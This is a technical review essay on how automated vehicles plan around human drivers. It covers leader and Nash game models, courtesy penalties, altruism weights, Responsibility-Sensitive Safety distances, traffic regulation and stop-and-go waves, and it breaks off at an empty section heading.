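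The leader car was reckless in only some of the tests. When the other car held its speed, the leader gave way because the predicted penalty for a collision outweighed the gain from going first. When the other car approached fast and then braked, the leader went, while the Nash and follower cars stayed where they were. These tests involved no human drivers, and a person who saw the other car stop would probably go after a second or two. Still, the tests show that equal treatment without a way to break ties can leave two vehicles waiting for each other indefinitely, and that leading is safe only if the other side agrees to follow.

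### The reply from the leader's side

Defenders of leader–follower planning say that somebody often does move first. Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, argue that a driver who wants to change lanes starts the sequence. She judges how others will respond and begins to move, and they then slow down or close the gap. Once the nose of her car is over the line, the driver behind can see the move, and undoing it takes time. Modeling the two as choosing simultaneously at that point would leave out what the driver behind already knows.

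This argument is good once the vehicle has moved, but before then its commitment exists only in its software. Yoo and Langari also limit this model to lane changes that a driver chooses to make. On a ramp, the driver in the slow lane can see the merge coming and may commit first by closing the gap.

The second reply is that Nash planning requires too much of people. A follower only has to respond to what she sees. At a Nash equilibrium, she has to anticipate the vehicle's plan while it anticipates hers, and both have to arrive at the same pair of plans. Lin and Tian point to level-k reasoning as a more realistic model, in which people think a few steps ahead ("he expects me to keep my speed, so he'll push in a little, so I'll ease off") and then stop. This amounts to stopping iterated best response after a few rounds.

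People probably do reason more like this, but such reasoning hurts the leader's plan more than the Nash plan. Suppose the driver in the push example reasons only that far, so she expects a push of 1 and slows by 0.5. The vehicle then gets −1.14 with the Nash push of 4/3 and −1.37 with the leader's push of 1.6, which is worse than the −1.25 it would have got by ignoring her reaction. If she doesn't react at all, it gets −2.22 with the Nash push and −2.72 with the leader's. The Nash plan may be based on a wrong model of how she thinks, but it depends less on her making room.

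## The case for charging the planner for what it imposes

In the push example, a Nash planner pushes less hard than a leader, but only because of how it models the other driver. Its reward function still doesn't include her losses. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) proposes changing the reward function so that the vehicle may still influence her but is penalized for inconveniencing her.

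Sun and colleagues argue that better planning has exposed an old fault in how designers set a vehicle's objective. Designers usually score a vehicle only on its own safety, speed and comfort. That did little harm while planners forecast other drivers' movements and kept clear of them, because those planners could not foresee that a driver would brake for the vehicle and so did not rely on it. A planner that can foresee this, given the same selfish objective, makes the vehicle cut people off and inch into junctions to go first. They think this is sometimes good driving but would not want to see it all the time. What designers leave out of the objective matters more as planners get better at maximizing it.

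### The courtesy term

Their planner minimises a cost with two parts:

$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\{0,\; C_H(u_R, u_H) - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

The first part is the vehicle's ordinary cost. The second is the courtesy term, where $C_H(u_R, u_H)$ is the human driver's cost under the vehicle's plan and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost she could have had in an alternative situation, the baseline. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the vehicle counts each unit of cost it adds to hers. As before, the vehicle plans as a leader and predicts her best response.

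Sun and colleagues subtract a baseline from the human driver's inconvenience so that the vehicle is not penalized for what it did not cause, such as a slow lorry in front of her. They also keep the penalty from falling below zero, so the vehicle gets no reward for leaving her better off than the baseline. This follows prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

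Subtracting the baseline doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost, because the baseline is the same for every plan within a planning cycle. Only the cut-off at zero can change the vehicle's choice, and only if some plan would leave the human driver better off than the baseline.

### Three baselines

The baseline could be what she would have done if the vehicle had not been there, if it had acted only to help her, or if it had carried on as it was, for example by holding its speed.

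The three baselines agree in many encounters, but Sun and colleagues simulate one where the same formula counts opposite behaviors as courteous, depending on the baseline. A human driver wants to turn right while the automated vehicle approaches from her left, going straight. If the vehicle were absent or fully helpful, she would turn at once. Compared with either of these baselines, waiting leaves her much worse off, so the vehicle brakes and she goes first. If the vehicle held its speed, the best she could do would be to slow down. Compared with that baseline, waiting leaves her no worse off, so the vehicle goes first.

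No plan can leave her better off than a fully helpful vehicle would, so with that baseline the cut-off never applies, and the vehicle drives exactly as if its planner had added $\lambda$ times her whole cost. The same is usually true when the baseline is the vehicle's absence and only two cars are involved. Only the third baseline regularly gives a different result, and it treats the vehicle as entitled to its present motion. If the vehicle in the push example is already pushing by 1, any push up to 1 incurs no charge, and no weight, however large, will reduce the push below 1.

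Sun and colleagues defend the third baseline by arguing that the vehicle may have a passenger, whose needs count too. But none of the three baselines accounts for right of way, which many drivers would use to decide who had imposed on whom. In the right-turn case, the third baseline gives the conventional answer if the vehicle is on the priority road, but it gives the same answer if the vehicle has the yield sign.

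### The price in the push example

If the vehicle is absent, $u = 0$ and the human driver's reward is 0. If it pushes by $u$, she slows by $u/2$ and her reward is $-u^2/2$, so the courtesy term is $u^2/2$. The planner maximises

$$-(u-2)^2 - \tfrac{u^2}{4} - \lambda \tfrac{u^2}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad u = \frac{4}{2.5 + \lambda}.$$

| Weight $\lambda$ | Push $u$ | Her change of speed $h$ | Vehicle's reward before the charge | Her reward | Total |
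|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −1.28 | −2.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.89 | −0.89 | −1.78 |
| 1 | 1.14 | −0.57 | −1.06 | −0.65 | −1.71 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −1.25 | −0.50 | −1.75 |

At a weight of 0, the vehicle pushes as hard as the leader. At 0.5 the push falls to the Nash value, and at 1.5 it falls to 1, the same push that a planner ignoring the driver's reaction would choose. But the courteous planner predicts that she will slow by 0.5, and it pushes less because of that.

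Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 therefore saves the driver many more points than the vehicle loses, as the move from leading to Nash did. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 saves her only slightly more than the vehicle loses. Their combined total is highest at a weight of 1, where the vehicle counts her points the same as its own.

### Simulated and recorded driving

Sun and colleagues ran their simulations at one-tenth scale. When both cars started at 0.85 m/s (8.5 m/s at full size), a selfish vehicle changed lanes close in front of the human driver, and she braked. With a larger weight on courtesy, the vehicle left a bigger gap, and with the largest weight she could keep her speed. At 0.9 m/s, the selfish vehicle accelerated and cut in, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind her. When turning left across her path, the selfish vehicle went at once and made her brake, while the courteous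 one waited in the middle of the junction until she had passed.

The researchers tested whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They took 153 changes to the left lane from recordings of Interstate 80 in California and used 100 to learn two cost functions, one with a courtesy term and one without. On the other 53, the version with the term produced paths closer to what the drivers had done and left larger gaps for the driver behind. Adding the term also reduced the weight on keeping to the speed limit about a hundredfold, from 20,800 to 196 relative to the weight on reaching the new lane. Without it, the speed weight was probably accounting for behaviour that courtesy explains better.

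The 53 drives played no part in the learning, so the extra term was not just fitting noise. But some of what looks like courtesy may be self-protection. A driver who leaves room may be trying to avoid being hit from behind, and the selfish version included distance from surrounding cars only as a simple formula.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, define courtesy as changing the other driver's likely behaviour as little as possible from what it would be if the vehicle were absent. In their roundabout simulations, a purely courteous vehicle kept 10.26 metres from the other car on average, against 8.74 for a selfish one, and the encounter took 4.38 seconds instead of 4.63. The encounter was shorter because the courteous vehicle sped up to get out of the way when it was ahead, rather than always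 yielding.

They also estimated what motivated the drivers in 219 recorded pairs. Among drivers entering a roundabout, courtesy was the dominant motive 49% of the time at an American one with stop signs, 31% at an American one with yield signs and 14% at a German one with yield signs. The last two figures come from 25 and 26 pairs at a single roundabout each, so they are weak evidence about differences between the two countries. Still, the results suggest that designers have no single human level of courtesy to copy.

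### Shares, angles and limits

Other planners drop the baseline and divide the weight between the two drivers. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) maximises $\alpha R_R + (1-\alpha) R_H$, where $\alpha$ is the vehicle's selfishness. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, expresses the trade-off as an angle $\varphi$, with weight $\cos\varphi$ on one's own reward and $\sin\varphi$ on other people's. At 0° a driver is selfish, at 45° she weighs both equally, and at 90° she cares only about others. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses the angle to weigh a vehicle's own outcome against social welfare. If the planner predicts the other driver's response in the same way in each case, the three parameters express the same trade-off, with $\lambda = (1-\alpha)/\alpha = \tan\varphi$.

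Bansal and colleagues tested their version on 19 drivers, after excluding two unlicensed recruits. Each drove a simulated car that had to swap lanes with an automated vehicle before the road ended, 100 or 200 metres ahead.

| Weight on the vehicle's own reward | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human failed to change lanes | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
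| Vehicle failed to change lanes | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

People and the vehicle both did best when the vehicle gave its own reward a weight of 0.6. People changed lanes significantly faster with that vehicle than with the fully selfish one, and the vehicle was no slower. The fully selfless vehicle did worst. Its reward did not depend on which lane it ended up in, so it steered back and forth, and participants rated it the least considerate.

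This is good evidence against the extremes, but it does not show that consideration alone produced the gain. The planner modelled the human as maximising the same weighted sum as the vehicle. When the vehicle was fully selfish, the planner therefore predicted that she would help it reach its goal, and Bansal and colleagues think this false prediction made the vehicle keep changing its plan.

A designer can also limit what the vehicle imposes on other drivers. In *Interaction-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles using Bi-level Optimization*, Burger, Fischer and colleagues simulate a vehicle with a target speed of 10 m/s that moves in front of a driver who wants to travel at 15 m/s. When the planner puts no weight on her cost, the vehicle changes lanes at once and she has to slow down behind it. With equal weights, it drives faster than its target speed to hold her up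 less. With 99% of the weight on her cost, it can become as overcautious as a predict-then-plan vehicle.

Their alternative is a courtesy constraint, which rejects any plan that would make her brake harder than 2 m/s². The planner can impose this limit because it replaces her optimisation with the mathematical conditions for her best response, and solves for both cars together. The vehicle met the limit by accelerating as it changed lanes. Imposing on her within the limit carries no penalty, and no gain to the vehicle can justify exceeding it. In the push example, a rule against slowing her by more than 0.5 gives a push of 1, the same as a weight of 1.5. *FORESEE* (2026), a lane-change model, similarly rules out harsh braking by the cars involved, even when it is safe, because it disrupts traffic.

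Vehicles can also learn altruism by trial and error. In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained automated vehicles for 15,000 simulated episodes. The reward combined each vehicle's own progress with that of other automated vehicles and nearby human drivers. The task was to let a car on a ramp merge into dense traffic, which required several vehicles to cooperate. When a simulated human drove the merging car, most attempts failed if the automated vehicles were selfish, but most succeeded if their reward included human drivers' progress. Too much altruism made traffic flow worse again. Even with the best network, vehicles crashed in 4.8% of the most varied test episodes, which is far too often for real roads.

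### Who sets the weight

Sun and colleagues concede that the weight on courtesy is hard to set. Learning it from recorded driving reproduces how courteous people are, which may not be how courteous an automated vehicle should be. They suggest that designers might set the weight higher, particularly for vehicles with nobody on board.

Too high a weight $\lambda$ brings back the freezing robot problem. In the merge game, a driver who yields gets 1 instead of the 3 she would have had without the vehicle, so the vehicle is charged $2\lambda$ for going. If she is certain to yield, going is worth $3 - 2\lambda$ and waiting is worth 1, so the vehicle goes only if $\lambda$ is below 1. If she might not yield, the charge also includes her loss in a crash. A weight of 0.5 then raises the probability of yielding that the vehicle needs before it goes from 0.913 to 0.970.

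Supporters can reply that the merge game exaggerates the human driver's loss by making it equal to the vehicle's gain. A driver who eases off for two seconds probably loses much less than a vehicle that would otherwise stop at the end of the ramp, and a weight of 1 would then allow the merge. But comparing the two losses requires a common scale, which can't be inferred from her behaviour alone. Multiplying every number in her cost function by ten leaves her best response unchanged but makes the charge ten times as large. A limit in metres per second squared avoids this problem, and an inspector could check it.

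### The drivers behind

The 2018 planner is courteous to only one person. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the vehicle's lane while a human driver approaches in the other. A very courteous vehicle waits for her, and if another car is behind it, the vehicle backs up to stop that car from getting in her way. Sun and colleagues call this truly collaborative, though they doubt that it is practical on a real road. It also delays the car behind, and the formula does not count that delay.

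Yan, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning*, measured who gained and lost time at a simulated junction. A central controller learned when to stop automated vehicles on the main road so that cars on the side road could get out. With one vehicle in ten automated, the share of side-road cars that got through rose from 74.3% to 95.6%, and their median travel time fell by 61%. The courteous vehicles took about 13 seconds longer on average and held up some of the human drivers behind them, but the average travel time for human drivers on the main road hardly changed. The controller's reward counted every vehicle that got through, which discouraged it from holding up a long queue to help one driver.

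A courtesy term can likewise add up the losses of everyone affected. The weight then has to be lower, or the vehicle will become too cautious. If two more drivers behind the first each lost as much as she did in the push example, a weight of 0.5 would have the same effect as a weight of 1.5 on her loss alone.

### Estimating what she minds

The charge is only as accurate as the planner's estimate of the other driver's cost. Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, assume that the driver following the vehicle wants to travel at the speed limit, and they count helping her do so as courtesy. When the vehicle's angle went from 0° to 45°, the simulated driver's average gap fell from 31.63 to 15.34 metres, or from 2.17 to 1.08 seconds. With speeds recorded from five cars, the average gap in the traffic fell by 4 to 6%. Ozkan and Ma treat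 the smaller gaps as a benefit and suggest that the driver may trust the vehicle more, but they have not tested this on people. They also acknowledge that a cost function learned in advance may not match the real driver.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that drivers generally cannot observe each other's goals, so they can realistically consider only each other's safety and comfort. Estimates of altruism can also be implausible. For a recorded merge on Interstate 80, *SocialTraj* (2025) put the yielding driver's angle at about 135°. The weight on her own interests is the cosine of that angle, which is negative, so taken literally she wanted to be worse off. She more likely had a reason to go slowly that the model left out.

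One answer is to penalize the planner for something easier to measure. *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) adds a weighted measure of collision risk to the objective the vehicle minimizes, calculated from the positions and speeds of the cars around it. A higher weight makes the vehicle leave those cars more space, and the planner doesn't need to estimate what their drivers want. But the measure leaves out delay, so a vehicle that crawls along well ahead of someone receives very little penalty. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* instead adjusts its payoffs during the merge as drivers react. Supporters can add that a planner without a courtesy term also assigns a value to the human driver's inconvenience, and that this value, zero, is almost certainly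 wrong.

### Courtesy that nobody expects

In the merge game, a vehicle that gives the driver's payoff more than half the weight prefers her to pass first. If she is equally generous, both yield and both get 0. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, simulated this in a lane change with a ten-second limit. When the cars agreed on who would go first, they finished in 4.87 or 6.25 seconds on average, depending on which one it was. When both yielded, they never finished. If the weight each driver gives the other's payoff is a random number between 0 and 1, then in half of all pairs both will yield or both will insist on going first.

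Geary and colleagues propose that each driver should allow for the other's altruism as well:

$$r_i^* = \frac{(1-\alpha_i)\,r_i + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,r_j}{1 - \alpha_i\alpha_j}$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two drivers' own rewards, and $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ are their levels of altruism. The formula assumes that each driver cares about what the other wants, including the other's concern for her. It reduces the share of clashing pairs to 39% if both drivers know both altruism levels.

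People do seem to take the other car's character into account. The researchers had 11 people change lanes in a simulator next to an automated car. Those who heard that it was more aggressive than they were merged behind it, and those who heard that it was less aggressive merged in front, although it drove by the same rules every time. A courteous vehicle with a reputation for pushing in may therefore end up waiting for a driver who is waiting for it. (If drivers know that it is courteous, some may take advantage.)

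The 2018 planner is poorly equipped to handle this because it models the human driver as minimising her own cost, and so predicts that she will go when it waits. Yet the same paper found that courtesy helps to explain how people drive. Giving the modelled driver her own courtesy term would let the planner predict that she might wait too.

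## The case for rules that limit reliance on others yielding

A courtesy term lowers a plan's score if the plan makes another driver brake, but the planner will still choose that plan if the manoeuvre's benefits outweigh the penalty. Supporters of fixed rules think software built to maximise a score should not decide how much to rely on other drivers braking. They want people to set a limit in advance, so that the planner chooses only among plans that respect it.

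Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed the best-known rules of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and they offered RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules:

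1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car in front.
2. Leave enough room when moving in front of another car.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The third rule means that priority does not entitle anyone to drive into someone else. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if she has enough distance to stop.

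RSS is less strict than a rule that a vehicle must never affect other road users, which Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues reject as over-cautious because the vehicle would block traffic. Under RSS, a car on a side road may pull out as long as the driver on the main road can stop in time. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a formal logic of duties, describes it as requiring vehicles to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively.

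### How much room a cut-in needs

The first two rules depend on a safe following distance. RSS calculates it for a bad case in which the front car brakes hard, and the driver behind speeds up until she reacts and then brakes only moderately:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear driver's response time, and $a$ is her maximum acceleration during that time. She then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

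When an automated vehicle merges from the ramp in front of a human driver, she becomes the rear driver. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, she responds in 0.5 seconds, she may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² before responding, and the vehicle may brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, she travels 10.25 metres before braking and reaches 21 m/s. If she then brakes at 4 m/s², she needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The vehicle stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres to avoid a collision. If she brakes at 6 m/s², a gap of 22.0 metres is enough.

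Both answers rely on the driver behind to brake. If the automated vehicle has to stop suddenly after merging, she must brake to avoid hitting it, however long the gap is. The rule therefore limits the vehicle's reliance on her but does not eliminate it.

Half a second is also a quick response for a person. The required gap grows a lot if she takes longer:

| Speed of both cars | Her response time | Gap if she brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap if she brakes at 6 m/s² |
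|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 73.4 m | 51.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.5 s | 5.7 m | 4.2 m |
| 5 m/s | 1.5 s | 16.2 m | 13.5 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others. They warn that traffic could not flow normally if drivers always assumed the worst. Assuming that the car ahead could stop instantly, for example, would increase the required gap from 40.4 metres to 65.4.

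### Who has to respond

Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthways and sideways, so RSS defines a situation as dangerous when both distances are unsafe. Each driver must then make a "proper response", which depends on which distance was still safe just before the situation became dangerous.

If the vehicle merges with a safe distance behind it and the gap later shrinks below that distance, the lengthways distance has just become unsafe. After her response time, the driver behind must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again, while the vehicle only has to avoid braking harder than 8 m/s². If the vehicle instead drifts towards her lane when she is already too close behind, the sideways distance has just become unsafe, so the vehicle must stop moving sideways and she may keep her speed.

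The size of the gap, not her willingness, therefore determines whether she has to make room. In the merge game, a planner goes whenever the probability $p$ that she yields is high enough. RSS forbids going if the gap is too short for her to stop, however high $p$ is. If the gap is long enough, RSS permits going without any estimate of $p$, on the assumption that she will brake if she must.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that nobody crashes if everyone complies with RSS. Two cars that start at a safe distance must enter a dangerous situation before they can collide, and when they first enter it, they still have just enough room to respond. If both respond properly, they return to a safe distance or stop closing in on each other, and the same argument applies again. The proof extends to a road with many cars because each neighbour only adds a limit on what a car may do, and the car obeys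 the strictest limit. It would fail if RSS also required drivers to speed up for tailgaters, since a driver might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for cars following one another, using a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

### Why supporters don't rely on testing

Human driving causes a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. A vehicle twice as dangerous as the target would still have a 14% chance of completing the test without a fatal accident.

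A simulator may predict one planner's crash rate correctly and still be wrong about the next, because the new planner may occasionally make a strange movement that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones. This concern applies especially to influence-aware planners, which choose movements to produce particular reactions. Engineers can check a rule about distances without knowing how people react to an unfamiliar movement, although they still have to assume that people brake.

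### Agreeing on assumptions and ranking rules

IEEE 2846, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022, lists what a safety model must make reasonable assumptions about in a set of common driving situations, such as how hard the car ahead may brake and how long the driver behind takes to respond. The standard does not set values for these assumptions, so two manufacturers could both follow it while one required a gap of 22 metres and the other 73.

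Rules can also conflict, for example when a vehicle can pass a broken-down lorry only by crossing a solid line. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks" for such cases in 2019. Each rule has a measure of how badly a plan violates it, and designers rank the rules. The planner compares plans on the highest-ranked rule first, and a lower rule matters only when the plans tie on those above it. If a limit on how hard the driver behind must brake ranks above progress, no amount of time saved can justify exceeding that limit.

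Under a strict ranking, a top rule of minimising the chance of a collision would always favour waiting on the ramp over merging, even if the difference were tiny, so progress would never count. A rule that the vehicle must keep at least the RSS distance avoids this, though someone has to set that distance. Waiting and a well-spaced merge both satisfy the rule, so the planner can choose the faster one.

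### What the rules cost in dense traffic

A rule against making anyone slow down can make merging impossible. RSS is less strict because it lets the vehicle rely on other drivers to brake normally, but the distances it requires are still long for a busy road.

To merge into dense traffic, a vehicle that obeys RSS must wait for an unusually long gap or for a driver to open one. A busy freeway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, which at 20 m/s leaves about 31 metres between cars that are 5 metres long. A merging vehicle of the same length needs a gap of 49 metres to keep even the shorter safe distance, 22 metres, from the cars ahead and behind. In a queue moving at 5 m/s, it needs just over 13 metres, but the average gaps in the 2019 dense-traffic merging simulations were 2.4 to 9.6 metres.

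Simulations of a learned policy suggest that vehicles can be cautious about responsibility for danger without merging less often. *CARGO* (2026) trained cooperating vehicles using estimates of who was responsible for a dangerous situation. In the densest traffic, they merged successfully in 31% of runs, against about 19% for the best rival method, and crashed less than half as often as the safest rival. Many of the remaining runs ended with neither a crash nor a merge. The policy did not use RSS's fixed distances, so these figures don't measure the effect of RSS itself.

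RSS still leaves the vehicle a way to encourage a driver to open a gap, because it measures sideways distance between the cars, not from the lane line. Suppose neither car is moving sideways, but each might drift at 0.2 m/s² for half a second before correcting at 0.8 m/s². If designers add a margin of 10 centimetres, the safe sideways distance is about 16 centimetres. If the driver's car is 85 centimetres from the line, the vehicle can then put half a metre of its body over the line and still comply.

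In the earlier example, 95% of drivers made room for a vehicle in that position. The vehicle can finish the merge if the driver makes room and move back if she doesn't. RSS therefore allows the vehicle to influence her a good deal, but not to complete the merge before she has made room. Lane-keeping laws may be stricter, though, and a startled driver may swerve by more than the formula allows for.

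### What the law requires

Traffic law also tends to limit how much one driver may impose on another. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, a driver required to give way must not proceed if doing so might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. This does not rule out making another driver slow down gradually.

The European Union sets numerical limits on this reliance for fully automated vehicles. Under its regulation, when a vehicle turns into a road where other traffic has priority, that traffic "should not have to decelerate", unless more specific traffic rules apply. But the regulation also sets a minimum time to collision, based on the approaching driver reacting in 1.5 seconds and braking at no more than 3 m/s². A vehicle turning across oncoming traffic may rely on such braking if the density of traffic justifies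 it. Manufacturers may use other values if they document them and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

For example, suppose a vehicle pulls out at 5 m/s in front of a driver travelling at 14 m/s. If she reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s², she needs a gap of 27 metres to slow to its speed without hitting it. At their initial closing speed of 9 m/s, that gap is a time to collision of 3 seconds. This assumes she reacts more slowly and brakes more gently than the driver in the RSS calculation. However, the time to collision is infinite when both cars travel at the same speed, so this test alone would let the vehicle merge just in front of her bumper at her speed. RSS would not, because it accounts for the vehicle braking suddenly afterwards.

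California's Vehicle Code gives no such figures. A driver turning left must yield to oncoming vehicles close enough to be a hazard at any time during the turn, and must keep yielding until the turn is reasonably safe. Once she has yielded and signalled, she may turn, and approaching drivers must yield to her. The code therefore lets a turning driver rely to some extent on others yielding, but a planner would need a definition of "hazard" to apply the rule.

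Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the principles that ministers use to assess vehicles to aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. A vehicle must also be able to drive legally, which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). They would require vehicles to follow traffic law, behave predictably and interact safely with others, but would not limit how hard a vehicle may make someone else brake. The consultation closed in September, and the government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

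The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems uses almost the same standard, that of a "competent and careful human driver". A UN forum approved the regulation in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object (United Nations, 2026). The United States belongs to a separate agreement with its own version of the text. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member country must put that version through its national process and may decline to adopt it.

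According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that would let manufacturers choose how to apply the human standard, without presuming that any method is better than another. A manufacturer could therefore defend either a planner that follows RSS or one that weighs the odds that a human driver will yield. Supporters of fixed rules wanted regulators to set the numbers, but so far the UN has largely left that choice to manufacturers.

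### Custom

Drivers often ignore formal rules and follow local habits. On the busy freeway above, the average driver keeps 31 metres from the car in front, less than the 40.4 metres that RSS requires if people brake at 4 m/s². An automated vehicle that kept the full distance would leave a gap that other drivers would be tempted to enter, and it would have to drop back each time one did. One respondent to an earlier British consultation warned that people may drive more aggressively around a vehicle that seems too cautious.

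Defenders of RSS can answer that it allows for custom. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the duty of care as following social norms that change over time, and a regulator who assumed braking of 6 m/s² would reduce the distance to 22.0 metres, well within normal driving practice. Turn-taking at the end of a closed lane is harder to accommodate because neither lane has fixed priority. Designers would have to make priority switch after each car, much as a traffic light does.

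Developers may also have good reason not to copy every human driving habit, since breaking a traffic rule can lead to citations and recalls even when everyone else breaks it. Under the British draft, developers who compare a vehicle with human drivers would use data on drivers who follow traffic rules, which excludes many common habits.

### Blame and safety

A more serious objection is that a rule can assign blame for a crash without preventing it. Suppose the vehicle merges 40.4 metres ahead of a driver, with both travelling at 20 m/s. RSS permits this gap if she is assumed to respond within half a second and brake at 4 m/s². An obstacle then makes the vehicle brake at 8 m/s² to a stop. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², she hits it at nearly 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. Under RSS she is responsible for the crash because she responded too late, but people in both cars could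 still be hurt.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept a similar result for pedestrians. If a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light, a vehicle with a green light may pass at normal speed without allowing for the chance that the pedestrian will step out. If the pedestrian does step out when the vehicle is too close to stop, the vehicle is not responsible. A careful driver might slow down anyway if the pedestrian were staring at a phone.

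Their main reply is the fifth rule, which says that when another driver fails to respond properly, the vehicle must take evasive action if it can do so without causing another crash. In the example, that could mean swerving onto an empty shoulder, but the rule can't help if there is nowhere to go.

Critics can also point out that the choice of numbers depends on an assumption about how people behave. A rule that assumes the other driver will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 also assumes that few drivers brake more gently than 6, and the rule was supposed to keep the planner from relying on this sort of estimate. But regulators can set the assumption openly, apply it to every manufacturer, and test it against measurements of real braking. A planner's estimate of $p$ can change from one driver to the next, and its errors may become visible only after a crash.

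A designer can combine a rule with predictions of how other drivers will respond. The rule sets the shortest gap that the vehicle may enter. The planner can still stay out of a permitted gap when the driver behind seems distracted, but it may not enter a shorter gap, even if it predicts that the driver will almost certainly yield.

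## The case for influencing traffic for everyone's benefit

Fixed rules and courtesy terms both treat another driver's braking as a loss to her, as it is in the merge game. In dense traffic, though, a vehicle can sometimes leave the drivers behind it better off by changing how they drive. Supporters of this kind of influence think the benefit justifies it. Their main example is the stop-and-go wave, a slowdown that travels backwards through traffic with no obstacle causing it. Drivers caught in the wave repeatedly brake and accelerate, which burns fuel without getting them to their destinations sooner.

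### How a wave grows

A driver notices a little late that the car ahead has slowed. By then the gap between them has shrunk, so she has to drop below the other car's speed to restore it. The driver behind her faces a bigger slowdown and does the same, and after enough cars somebody has to stop.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give a simple law for car following, called the optimal velocity model:

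$$\dot v = \alpha\,[V(s) - v]$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ is her gap to the car ahead, $V(s)$ is the speed she thinks right for that gap, and $\alpha$ is how quickly she corrects her speed. Suppose the car ahead speeds up and slows down slightly, in a regular cycle of frequency $\omega$. The law then implies that her own speed varies by the same amount multiplied by

$$\frac{\alpha k}{\sqrt{(\alpha k-\omega^2)^2+\alpha^2\omega^2}},$$

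where $k$ is the slope of $V$, or how much faster she wants to go for each extra metre of gap. For slow enough cycles this factor is above 1 whenever $k > \alpha/2$. Disturbances therefore grow if drivers react strongly to the gap or correct their speed slowly.

For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, a driver takes about two seconds to make most of a correction. If $k$ is also 0.5, it is twice the threshold of 0.25. The fastest-growing disturbance then repeats about every 18 seconds, and each car makes it 15% larger. After 20 cars it is about 18 times its original size, so a change of 0.3 m/s that nobody would notice grows to more than 5 m/s, although the formula is exact only for small changes. If the drivers corrected their speed twice as fast, the disturbance would not grow.

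### How one vehicle stops it

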